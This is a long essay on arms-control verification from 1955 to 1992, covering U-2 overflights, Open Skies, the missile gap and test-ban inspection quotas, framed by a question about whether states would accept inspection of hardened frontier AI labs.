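# From spying to agreed inspection: arms control from 1955 to 1992 and the case of secured AI labs

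## How does inspecting a rival's weapons differ from spying on them?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or keep. A state that signs one needs to know whether its rival is complying, and it has broadly two ways to find out, spying and inspection with the rival's consent. The United States used both, three decades apart, at Kapustin Yar, a Soviet missile range near the lower Volga.

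On 10 September 1957 an American U-2 spy plane photographed the Soviet missile range at Kapustin Yar from high altitude. Two weeks later, the CIA's *Mission Coverage Summary Mission B 4059 10 September 1957* (1957) listed what analysts could make out. Inside a double fence they saw two possible launching pads, with an unidentified object on one of them. Elsewhere on the range they guessed at underground works from the shape and colour of the ground. Many of the entries are marked "prob" or "poss". The list also includes uranium mines, salt workings, airfields and the bombers parked on them, because the camera photographed whatever lay under the flight path. CIA officers had expected pictures of Kapustin Yar to be "extraordinarily rewarding", and they had so little firm data on Soviet missiles that even a picture of an unidentified object on a pad was useful.

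In August 1988 Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, director of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, brought a team of inspectors to the range, where the Soviet government was expecting them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required both countries to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, describes how the hosts opened both ends of a canister so that the Americans could measure the missile inside and confirm that it was an SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three warheads. Soviet crews destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s at Kapustin Yar in May 1991. The cover photograph of Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the inspection agency's official history, shows an American naval captain and a Soviet colonel signing the same inspection report.

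So the inspectors got a firm answer, which the owner of the missiles countersigned, to a narrow question. They learned nothing about uranium mines.

### Permission

*Unilateral monitoring* means watching a rival without its permission, using spies, intercepted signals, aircraft or satellites. *Cooperative monitoring* requires the watched state's agreement and includes data exchanges, overflights and inspections. In an *on-site inspection*, inspectors from the other side or an international body visit a place where weapons or activities limited by an agreement may be found.

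Treaties use the term *national technical means* for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors when it uses them to check compliance. The term is deliberately vague. Negotiators have tended to avoid defining it, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), and officials also use it as a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services can find out. But treaties that permit these means usually do so only "in accordance with international law", a condition negotiators included to rule out espionage. A satellite passing over Kapustin Yar qualifies, but the 1957 flight would not have, because it went through Soviet airspace without permission.

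In treaties that rely on national technical means, each side also promises not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide weapons from them. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that states keep the right to obstruct intelligence gathering unrelated to a treaty. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because one satellite can check treaty compliance and gather other intelligence on the same orbit.

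Consent can run out, too. The United States and Russia would operate their satellites with or without a treaty, whereas inspections exist only inside one, a contrast that the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* sets out for American legislators. Some intelligence officials drew a sceptical conclusion from this sort of dependence. In August 1985 an arms control official sent the CIA's director a copy of Shearer's *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (1985), a monograph by a US Air Force colonel who wanted more inspection. The covering note asked why anyone would want a deal that could not be safe without inspectors, when the other party was hostile and "neurotic about secrecy and deception". (The official added that there were answers, "but they don't make me feel so good.")

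The state being inspected worries about *collateral information*, which is anything an inspector learns beyond whether the agreement is being kept. Inspectors who visit a base to look at one weapon will walk past others. Inspectors at a chemical plant will mostly see lawful production and may learn commercial secrets. Some treaties therefore let the host reject individual inspectors or cover equipment that the treaty does not limit. These precautions reduce the problem but do not remove it. OTA, the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, called the trade-off between checking compliance and exposing secrets "unavoidable" in the case of chemical plants.

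### Facts and judgements

*Monitoring* means gathering facts, and *verification* means judging from those facts whether a state is complying. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters because a state can be very good at monitoring a rival and still struggle to judge whether the rival is complying.

The Congressional Research Service breaks verification into stages. The treaty text defines what is allowed. Sensors and inspectors collect data, and analysts sort it, compare sources and try to clear up ambiguities. Political leaders then decide whether what remains amounts to a violation and, if so, how to respond. The American-Soviet treaties placed no authority above the parties. Each government judged compliance for itself and took its complaints to a joint commission.

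The dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, shows that two sides can agree on what has been observed and still disagree on whether it violates a treaty. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles, each side could build large early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. In the early 1980s the United States detected one under construction deep inside the Soviet Union. Nobody disputed that the radar was there. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and proposed a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, judge that the radar could not have contributed much to defending Soviet territory, and that Washington's decision to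 pursue the matter in full force was political. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation. More photographs would not have settled the dispute sooner, because it was about what the treaty meant and what the radar was for.

Shearer explains why verification is also harder than ordinary military intelligence. An intelligence service watches places where military activity normally happens, such as test ranges and shipyards, and rough numbers are often enough. To verify a ban, a government needs evidence that the banned activity isn't happening anywhere, including places where a cheat would try to hide it, and it may need exact counts. It also needs evidence that it can show to others. A secret agent's report may convince a president, but the president cannot read it out at the United Nations. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government could publish photographs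 of the missile sites, and Shearer doubts that its own agencies would have agreed on Soviet intentions without them. A government can use an inspector's signed report in public without giving away a source, which is probably the least appreciated advantage of inspection over spying.

No set of checks catches everything. In the 1970s the American standard was "adequate" verification, meaning the United States could detect militarily significant cheating early enough to respond. In the 1980s the Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which was supposed to catch smaller violations as well, though the Congressional Research Service finds that the two standards sounded much alike when officials defended an actual treaty before the Senate. How much checking is enough depends on what a cheat would gain. Shearer reckoned that a few hundred hidden warheads would hardly have changed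 the balance with the arsenals of the 1980s, but would have given the cheat clear superiority if both sides had cut nearly to zero.

### From satellites to inspection on demand

Methods of watching differ in *intrusiveness*, or how far they reach into the affairs of the watched state. Satellites are among the less intrusive methods. Their operators need no permission and choose when and where to look, but they cannot see into underground works or pick out small activities inside a large building, and the watched state can do its sensitive work at night. A state can also agree to make satellite observation easier. Under the START treaty of 1991, which cut long-range nuclear forces, each side could ask the other to open the roofs of its missile silos for a set time so that it could count what was inside by satellite.

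Data exchange requires a little more from each state, which must give the other a list of its limited weapons, with numbers, locations and technical details, and keep it up to date. The list proves nothing by itself, since a state can falsify it, but the other side can check it. If a weapon turns up in the wrong place, the host has to explain the discrepancy.

An aircraft on an agreed overflight flies closer to the ground than a satellite and can carry a wide range of instruments. The country below has to consent, so the parties must negotiate the arrangement in advance. The crew may also see things the treaty doesn't cover.

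Inspectors can also visit sites in person. The host of a scheduled visit knows the date and can prepare, which is convenient for everyone but limits what the visit can prove. Short-notice visits leave less time to hide things. The inspectors' tools can be simple. The Americans who were about to visit more than a hundred Soviet and East European sites in 1988 would carry tape measures, flashlights, weight scales and cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*.

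In *portal monitoring*, resident inspectors live beside a factory and constantly watch everything leaving it that is large enough to matter. Under the INF Treaty, each side could station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one of the other's plants, for between three and thirteen years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah. Ten years earlier, the idea had been "unthinkable", according to *Poking and prying for peace*, a 1991 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

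At the far end is inspection on demand, or challenge inspection, where one state suspects a violation and asks to see a particular place soon. In its pure form ("anytime, anywhere") it hardly exists. Real treaties limit the equipment, the area and the length of the stay, and some let the host refuse. It belongs at the far end because the inspecting side picks the place, so a state with something to hide, lawful or not, cannot know beforehand which site it will have to open. The inspectors living at Votkinsk were closer to Soviet missiles, and for longer, than any challenge team would be, but they could watch only the one plant that both governments had named. Because the host cannot predict the site, the right to challenge can be worth having even if it is rarely used. Shearer argued that the opportunity to inspect was what mattered, because any leak or small mistake might then bring inspectors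 to the site.

American governments proposed on-site inspection to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years before the INF Treaty, but few agreements in that time included it. *An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, a declassified American study, attributes this to the intrusiveness of such inspections.

### The open society and the closed one

The Cold War rivals were the United States and its NATO allies, and the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies. The United States was much more open about its weapons than the Soviet Union. Congress debated them in public hearings, the Pentagon published annual reports, and trade magazines such as *Aviation Week* reported much of what those sources left out. The Soviet government controlled what its citizens could publish and whom they could meet, and it guarded military information especially closely.

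So when both sides admitted inspectors on the same terms, the Soviet Union gave up more than the United States did. A Soviet planner could already get a good count of a new American missile from the newspapers and the budget, while an American planner had to photograph the Soviet equivalent from orbit. Shearer thought Soviet resistance "understandable" for this reason, and thought the fear of espionage behind it was probably real as well as useful in bargaining. The Soviet leadership also kept power at home partly by limiting contact with foreigners, which inspections would increase.

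The imbalance had limits, because the United States was open about budgets and numbers but still had plenty to lose by revealing how its technology worked. American firms had trade secrets, and a foreign inspection team might violate the protections that American law gave to private property and persons. When Soviet inspectors began to arrive, their hosts discovered what the Los Angeles Times (1989) called "a reciprocal discomfort", including the cost of protecting US secrets from them.

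### Dates

- **1955:** President Eisenhower proposes mutual aerial inspection, and the Soviet Union refuses.
- **1960:** The United States launches its first successful reconnaissance satellite.
- **1972:** The two powers sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles (together, SALT I).
- **1979:** They sign SALT II, which never enters into force.
- **1986:** Thirty-five states adopt the Stockholm Document on military exercises in Europe.
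- **1987:** The United States and the Soviet Union sign the INF Treaty, and inspections begin the following July.
- **1991:** They sign START, and the Soviet Union breaks up at the end of the year.
- **1992:** Russia, the United States and other states in Europe and North America sign the Treaty on Open Skies.
- **2011:** New START enters into force.
- **2019:** The INF Treaty ends.
- **2020–2021:** The United States and then Russia leave the Treaty on Open Skies.
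- **2023:** Russia suspends its participation in New START.
- **2026:** New START expires.

### The AI case

A *frontier AI lab* is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models. Training produces *model weights*, the numbers that constitute a model. A thief who copies the weights has the model itself, whereas a spy who photographs a missile has only information about it. *Compute* is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in large data centres, that labs need to train and run models. A *hardened lab* has security good enough to keep out the best-resourced foreign intelligence services. A government facing a rival's hardened labs would lose much of what it could otherwise learn without the rival's consent. The question is whether it would then seek negotiated inspection, whether the rival would agree, and whether events between 1955 and 1992 give reason to expect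 so.

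## Why did Open Skies fail in 1955, and what replaced it?

In the early 1950s American officials feared that a war with the Soviet Union would start with a surprise attack like the one on Pearl Harbor. In early 1954 RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, warned in a study that such an attack might destroy 85 per cent of America's strategic bombers, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*. The United States had little hope of seeing the preparations because it could see so little of the Soviet Union. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by Bird and Bird that the CIA published, reports that foreigners could not even visit most regions of the country.

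In June 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to President Eisenhower, gathered a panel of experts at the Quantico marine base in Virginia to suggest what the president might propose at a summit in Geneva the following month. *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990) traces the idea of mutual aerial inspection to Max Millikan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had heard it at an arms control discussion and brought it to the panel. The panel believed that the United States was ahead in most kinds of military power but might lose its lead within five years. It wanted a proposal that would test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. If not, the United States could start spending heavily to stay ahead. The panel recommended that the two countries inspect each other's bases before agreeing to any limits on weapons, to find out what inspection could achieve.

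The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, was doubtful and annoyed. Dulles (1955), in *Memorandum of a Conversation*, records telling Rockefeller on 12 July that it was improper for the president to get this sort of advice from outside the State Department. Rockefeller had just handed over a booklet called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". He went to Paris to be near the summit and won over Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On the evening of 20 July, with the summit under way, Eisenhower and his advisers agreed to make the offer the next day.

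### Blueprints, cameras and control posts

Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, asked the Soviet Union to join the United States in taking two steps immediately. Each country would give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments", covering its whole territory. Each would also provide airfields and other facilities so that the other could photograph the country from the air, take as many pictures as it liked and carry them home to study. The blueprints would show where forces and bases were. Eisenhower confirmed a week later that they would not include the designs of nuclear weapons.

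Eisenhower's Open Skies offer contained no cuts in weapons. He said the United States would reduce its arms only after an inspection system had proved itself, and only as far as that system could support. He added that no known inspection method could make certain that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union had proposed its own plan against surprise attack on 10 May, and its premier, Nikolai Bulganin, repeated it at Geneva. International observers would staff control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, and raise the alarm if they saw forces massing. In the proposal, the Soviet Union conceded that a state might evade control and build hydrogen bombs in secret.

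Each government had designed a system to detect the attack it feared. Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, told Eisenhower that the observation posts in the Soviet plan were meant to reveal any forward movement of national forces. Eisenhower concluded that the Russians were thinking about land warfare and large bodies of men, as people whose country had been invaded by land in 1941 might. The Americans were thinking about bombers. The American plan would also have exposed much more, because aircraft with cameras and no restrictions on their routes could photograph every base in the country. An observer at a railway junction would see only what passed through it, and the host government would know exactly where he was.

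### The correspondence

Bulganin, who was chairing the session, responded warmly enough to give Eisenhower some hope. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, describes Khrushchev's reaction over drinks afterwards as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev thought the scheme would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. Eisenhower then told Marshal Zhukov, the wartime commander, that Zhukov would surely have paid many rubles for good photographs of German positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that this was true in time of war.

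In late August the United States gave a United Nations disarmament subcommittee an outline of the scheme. The two sides would exchange similar types of information simultaneously, on an agreed schedule, and observers on the ground would spot-check it. Each country would fly its own aircraft over the other's territory with a representative of the host country on board. The outline also included the Soviet control posts. Eisenhower privately thought these impractical because they needed so many inspectors, but he was willing to accept them as part of a bargain.

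Bulganin replied by letter on 19 September. He did not object in principle to exchanging military information, but thought that all states should submit it to an international body. He also complained that the American plan left out bases on foreign territory, which was a fair point, since the United States had many close to Soviet borders. In October the Americans offered to extend the inspections to other countries, including those that hosted their bases. The Soviet position did not change. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that Moscow might consider aerial photography, but only at the final stage of a programme that reduced armaments and banned atomic weapons.

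The General Assembly voted 56 to 7 on 16 December to urge priority for both the Eisenhower and the Bulganin plans, with the Soviet bloc against. Bulganin declined aerial inspection again on 1 February 1956. A month later Eisenhower (1956), in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U. S. S. R*, again accepted the Soviet proposal for ground teams and repeated that inspection should cover both countries' forces abroad. He added that if the system worked, the United States would join others in ending production of nuclear material for weapons. By then the dispute had more or less settled into whether inspection should come before disarmament, as the Americans wanted, or after it, as the Soviet leaders wanted.

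### Did Eisenhower mean it?

Propaganda was part of the plan. On the eve of the speech, Dulles wrote in a secret cable to Washington (*Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*) that the offer might deprive the Soviet Union of the advantage it drew from the slogan "ban the bomb". Military advisers agreed that the United States would gain more information than the Soviet Union would. Dulles also insisted that nobody in Washington hint that the move "was premeditated and prearranged", and the president's delegation kept the offer from the British and French.

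Eisenhower also had an alternative ready. In November 1954 he had approved development of the U-2, a spy plane designed to fly higher than Soviet defences could reach. The Cold War Museum, drawing on Michael Beschloss's history of the U-2 affair, quotes him as saying that he would give Open Skies "one shot" and fly the U-2 if the Soviets refused.

But American officials also did a good deal of planning that makes sense only if they thought the Soviets might accept. Five days after the speech, a committee of the heads of the US intelligence agencies discussed setting up a task force on the proposal. The task force worked on the assumption that the Soviet Union would accept, according to its papers, which survive in the same file as the Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (1955). Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, appointed eight more groups to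 plan inspections of everything from the navy to the steel industry. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows even Dulles urging colleagues in private not to treat the plan as a propaganda stunt.

So the offer was probably sincere, in that Washington would have gone through with it. Between August 1955 and March 1956 the Americans added the control posts and then the overseas bases, and a government interested only in a refusal would have had no reason to keep improving its terms. But Washington also had little to lose by making the offer. The United States was the more open society, so it would learn more than it gave away if Moscow accepted. A refusal would make Eisenhower look like the man of peace and give him a justification for new weapons and for the U-2.

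### Testing the Soviet objections

Khrushchev called the plan espionage, which was close to the truth. According to the American task force's papers, the inspection plan would include a "list of intelligence targets for inspection", and its findings would go to the Watch Committee, which looked for signs of a coming attack. American officials saw nothing underhand in this, since warning of an attack is intelligence whoever collects it. Unlike later inspection agreements, Open Skies limited no weapons, so there was no compliance to check and no way to separate the facts an inspector needed from collateral information in the photographs.

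The more serious objection was about targeting. *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), a history of Soviet policy by two Soviet foreign ministry officials, explains that the United States could have used the locations of Soviet strategic sites to aim its nuclear weapons more accurately. In 1955 the United States had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. With good enough maps, it might have been able to destroy the Soviet nuclear force before the Soviets could use it, which strategists call a disarming first strike. Secrecy about the locations of its few bombers and missiles gave the weaker side some of the protection it would otherwise have needed from larger numbers or concrete shelters.

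The two serving diplomats who wrote this account 35 years later had an interest in making old Soviet policy look rational. But the Soviet government had made much the same charge at the time. In an August 1957 statement quoted by Boulden, it said that NATO's commanders wanted aerial surveys to locate the most important Soviet industrial and communications centres in preparation for "aggressive war". Some Americans had a similar fear of Soviet aircraft. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of them over the United States on "peaceful" reconnaissance, all dropping nuclear bombs at once.

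Dulles thought that Open Skies would prevent nuclear war, because no state would start one unless it was certain of escaping a devastating reply. But that certainty depends partly on knowing where the other side's weapons are. Aerial photographs would have reassured the Americans that no attack was coming, and also helped them plan one of their own. The terms were the same for both sides, but the Soviet Union had less to gain, because American bases were already much easier to find and it had fewer weapons to hit them with. The American documents themselves support the argument that the photographs would have helped with targeting. This does not show that Eisenhower intended to use them that way, but a cautious Soviet planner could not have ruled it out.

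Other objections are weaker. Bulganin told the Soviet parliament in August 1955 that the two countries were so vast that anything could be hidden from an aerial camera. If that were true, the cameras would have been little use to spies or bombers either. His argument is still partly right, because a photograph may locate one base well enough for someone to bomb it without proving that there are no others. The complaint about overseas bases cannot have been decisive, because the Americans met it and the Soviet Union still refused.

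The Soviet demand for disarmament before inspection deserves more respect. Andrei Gromyko complained for the Soviet side in 1956 that the American plan separated control from any actual disarmament, and he was right. Kokeyev and Androsov say the Soviet Union did not want inspectors gathering intelligence while both arsenals stayed as they were, because the military balance was against it. Either order put one side at risk, since inspection first would have exposed the weaker side and disarmament first would have required the United States to cut its forces on trust.

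Moscow did make limited concessions. In November 1956 it offered to consider aerial photography in Europe up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two alliances, a zone that would have ended at roughly the Soviet border. The following April it offered to open about 7.1 million square kilometres of its own Far East in return for a similar area of the United States. The Americans considered such an exchange unequal if the Soviet area held few military or industrial sites. These offers fit the targeting argument fairly well, since the Soviet government was more willing to show forces in central Europe and thinly settled land than the heart of the country. The talks failed in the summer of 1957, and in May 1958 the Soviet Union vetoed an American proposal at the Security Council for an inspection zone in the Arctic. Open Skies then received little attention until President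 George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989.

### The U-2

A U-2 first flew over Soviet territory on 4 July 1956, four months after Eisenhower's last long letter to Bulganin. It flew at around 70,000 feet, and its designers had hoped it would avoid detection, but Soviet radar detected it. The Soviet government protested within days, giving dates and cities, though it described the aircraft as a twin-engined bomber. The US government replied that no "military" aircraft had flown over the Soviet Union, which was true because the U-2 belonged to the CIA and its pilots had resigned from the Air Force. Eisenhower still stopped the flights for a while.

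For the next four years, the United States denied the flights and the Soviet Union mostly kept quiet. The State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* explains that a public complaint would have drawn attention to the fact that the Soviet Union could not shoot the planes down. The CIA flew only 24 missions over the country in all, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. Each one risked an international crisis, so Eisenhower approved them individually and sparingly. No U-2 crossed Soviet territory for more than 16 months before the flight of 9 July 1959 over the missile range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, at a time when American anxiety about Soviet missiles was close to its height.

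On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, had taken off from Pakistan and was heading for Norway across 2,900 miles of Soviet airspace. American officials, assuming that Powers was dead, said that a weather plane had strayed off course after its oxygen supply failed. Khrushchev then announced that the Soviet Union had captured Powers alive and recovered most of the aircraft, including the camera.

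Eisenhower admitted on 11 May that he had known of the whole programme. He argued that such flights were necessary for national defence as long as there was no open skies agreement. Khrushchev could hardly accept that without conceding a right to spy, and he demanded an apology. When Eisenhower refused, the Soviet delegation walked out of a Paris summit where the leaders had planned to discuss Berlin and a possible arms control or test ban treaty. Spying without permission had given the United States information it badly wanted, but it had also ruined a chance to negotiate.

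A replacement for the U-2 was nearly ready when Powers was shot down. *The Cold War Setting* recounts that in 1958 the US Air Force publicly cancelled a satellite project and restarted it in secret under the name Corona. Corona satellites photographed the ground from orbit and dropped the exposed film back to earth in capsules. The first capsule with usable pictures of Soviet territory came down in August 1960, about three and a half months after Powers was shot down. Satellites had no pilot to capture, and they passed over regions that no U-2 had visited. They also gave the United States overhead photographs without the Soviet officer who would have been on board under Open Skies. Satellites later made it possible for the two powers to sign treaties that did not depend on inspectors.

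### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Between the Soviet refusal of Open Skies and the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, American analysts had to estimate Soviet forces that they largely could not see. Their estimates of both bombers and long-range missiles were badly wrong.

In May 1955 an American estimate projected 600 Soviet long-range bombers by 1960. That July, at an air show near Moscow, the Soviet air force flew the same few Bison jet bombers past the spectators several times over, and foreign observers counted scores of them. American analysts more than doubled their projection, the Cold War Museum reports. A year later U-2s photographed nine bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. This did not prove that the aircraft weren't being built somewhere, but it was enough for the White House to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers to catch up. The Soviet Union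 built only about 150 Bisons in all, according to Weapons and Warfare. (The projection had covered other types too, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it.)

The missile gap was a larger affair. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States and that no defence could stop. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American listening posts and radars could follow test flights, so analysts knew a fair amount about those. In an estimate of early 1960, reproduced in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, American agencies counted 25 ICBM firings and judged the programme orderly, not a crash effort. They also admitted "serious gaps" in what they knew about production and deployment. To fill these gaps, they worked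 out what Soviet industry could probably build and what Soviet leaders would probably want.

The guesses depended heavily on which agency made them. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the agencies' forecasts from a year earlier. In September 1961 most agencies cut their figures sharply in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate published by the State Department, but Air Force intelligence dissented. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, put the first-generation force at four launchers in one complex.

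| Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, forecast in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, forecast in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| US Army and Navy, forecast in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| US Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Other US agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later US figures | 4 | 205–235 (for mid-1964) |

The CIA's forecast for mid-1961 was therefore almost 40 times too high, and the Air Force's was 50 times too high. The forecasts for mid-1963 were closer, because the Soviet Union built large numbers of the successor to its cumbersome first missile, which it had never mass-deployed. The analysts had missed a Soviet decision, apparently made in about 1958, to wait for the better weapon. Satellite photographs could reveal that decision only indirectly, by showing no missiles in the places where they would otherwise have been.

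Secrecy was only one cause of the inflated forecasts. British intelligence worked from much the same raw material and came closer on ICBMs, although it did worse on shorter-range missiles. The US Army and Navy saw the same evidence as the Air Force and forecast a quarter as many ICBMs. The Air Force, which operated American bombers and ICBMs, stood to gain most from a high forecast, and Bird and Bird list biased analysis among the causes, along with limited collection and Soviet deception. Secrecy removed the evidence that might have settled the argument. A working group of American analysts concluded in April 1960 that Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site, yet the large forecasts remained for another year because nobody could show that there weren't more missiles hidden elsewhere.

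Photographs gradually showed that there was no missile gap. In early 1961 the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, who had firmly believed in the gap, went through Corona pictures, according to Military Wiki. Soviet launchers would have been too big to miss, and they saw none. More successful satellite missions followed that summer. Pictures of the test ranges helped analysts know what to look for, because launch sites in the field turned out to look much like them. By September the agencies believed that they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they had found two complexes that nobody had suspected. But the pictures also confirmed an estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, including sites laid out like the launch areas at Kapustin Yar.

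### Who gained from the bluff

For a time, the bluff helped Khrushchev by making the Soviet Union look like America's equal, or better, when it had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. Weapons and Warfare quotes Khrushchev's later admission that these were "only a symbolic counterthreat". The bluff may also have had some deterrent value, since an American planner who believed the Soviets had 150 missiles would have thought harder about a first strike than one who knew they had four.

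Some Americans also benefited from the idea of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. John F. Kennedy raised it in August 1958, while preparing his Senate re-election campaign, and used it again in the 1960 presidential election. According to the encyclopaedia article *Missile gap*, the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 missiles by 1963 against 130 American ones. The Air Force could cite the gap to argue for more weapons and equipment of nearly every kind.

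After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States spent heavily to begin or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, as Bird and Bird report. Sputnik was a real achievement and would have prompted some of this spending by itself, but Soviet boasts that the United States had no way to check made the case for more much harder to resist. Most of the Soviet missiles the Americans were racing against did not exist, and the Soviet Union then had to catch up with the missiles the Americans had built.

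Keeping the locations of its bases secret gave the Soviet Union some protection from a first strike, which a weak state had good reason to want. Claiming to have large numbers of missiles worked against that aim, because it gave the United States a stronger motive to look for them. When the September 1961 estimate reached Washington, Khrushchev and Kennedy were in the middle of a confrontation over Berlin, and Kennedy now knew that the United States was well ahead.

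## How did satellites allow treaties without inspectors?

Satellite photographs helped to end the missile gap, but they were little use in the talks on banning nuclear tests because they could not show an explosion deep underground. Those talks failed to produce a complete ban, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspectors. Nine years later, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles without inspectors by restricting only what satellites could photograph.

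### Earthquakes and explosions

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Kokeyev and Androsov recount that the experts recommended a worldwide network of roughly 170 control posts, and visits by inspectors whenever the instruments picked up a signal nobody could identify. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a treaty that October and stopped testing for nearly three years.

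Seismometers record the waves that earthquakes and underground explosions send through rock. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every station is a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations feel a push first and others a pull. With clear records from enough stations, a seismologist could often tell the two apart. But the waves from a small explosion are weak at distant stations, and the first movement may disappear into the background noise. The Soviet Union also had many small earthquakes. In early 1963 the American government believed that the Soviets could conceal underground tests of less than five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

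Inspectors could look for signs of a test on site, so the governments argued over how many visits to allow. In July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits a year to each country, while the Western governments wanted 20. The United States had gradually reduced its demand to seven by early 1963.

President Kennedy set out the American view on 28 December 1962 in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). Khrushchev had recently repeated his offer of two or three inspections, believing that an American negotiator had said two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had said eight to ten. He would accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site, as long as they could be sure they had reached the right one. Khrushchev also wanted to confine inspections to earthquake zones. Kennedy objected that unexplained tremors were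 most suspicious in places that rarely had earthquakes, though he conceded that such a tremor might happen to come from beside a secret defence installation.

Kennedy and Khrushchev also discussed "black boxes", unmanned seismic stations on each other's territory. Khrushchev offered three. Kennedy complained that the proposed sites lay outside the main earthquake zones, so the stations would detect more tremors but do little to identify them. He wanted several near Kamchatka, in the Far East, and Tashkent, in Central Asia.

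Suppose, for illustration, that 70 tremors a year remained unexplained and that five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would give them about a 20 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven visits about 42 per cent. Real inspectors would do better because they would pick the most suspicious tremors. Seven inspections were therefore a good deal better than three, but there was no number at which a doubtful quota suddenly became safe. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both quotas as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

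The Soviet offer had even less to do with seismology. Khrushchev told Kennedy in January 1963 that inspection was unnecessary in general and that he was agreeing to a quota only for the sake of a treaty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a study by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, quotes a 1963 paper on what American officials made of his position. They thought he was mainly worried about inspectors collecting information on targets. They also suspected that the Soviet leaders disliked having anyone on their territory whose authority did not come from them.

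Negotiators met ten times that January in New York and Washington. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the Soviet side handed over a list of its 73 permanent seismic stations, then ended the talks on the 31st. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, reports that in April the Western governments suggested about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. That was close to the Soviet figure, but Khrushchev was already hinting that he might withdraw his offer.

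The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a test ban by leaving out underground tests. Explosions in the air, under water and in space were easier to detect from outside a country's borders, and in August 1962 the United States and Britain had proposed banning only these, without inspection. On 2 July 1963 the Soviet government said it would sign such a treaty, and the three powers signed it on 5 August. Nuclear testing continued underground. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of the Johnson years, the Soviet Union then withdrew its offer of two or three inspections and argued that seismometers outside the country were enough.

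### From the freeze to SALT I

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the two sides "explore freezing the numbers and kinds of their strategic nuclear vehicles", meaning their missiles and bombers. His proposal also covered missile defences (Johnson 1964, *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference*). The American plan relied on extensive inspections. In July a British minister told Parliament there had been no progress "because the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard 1964).

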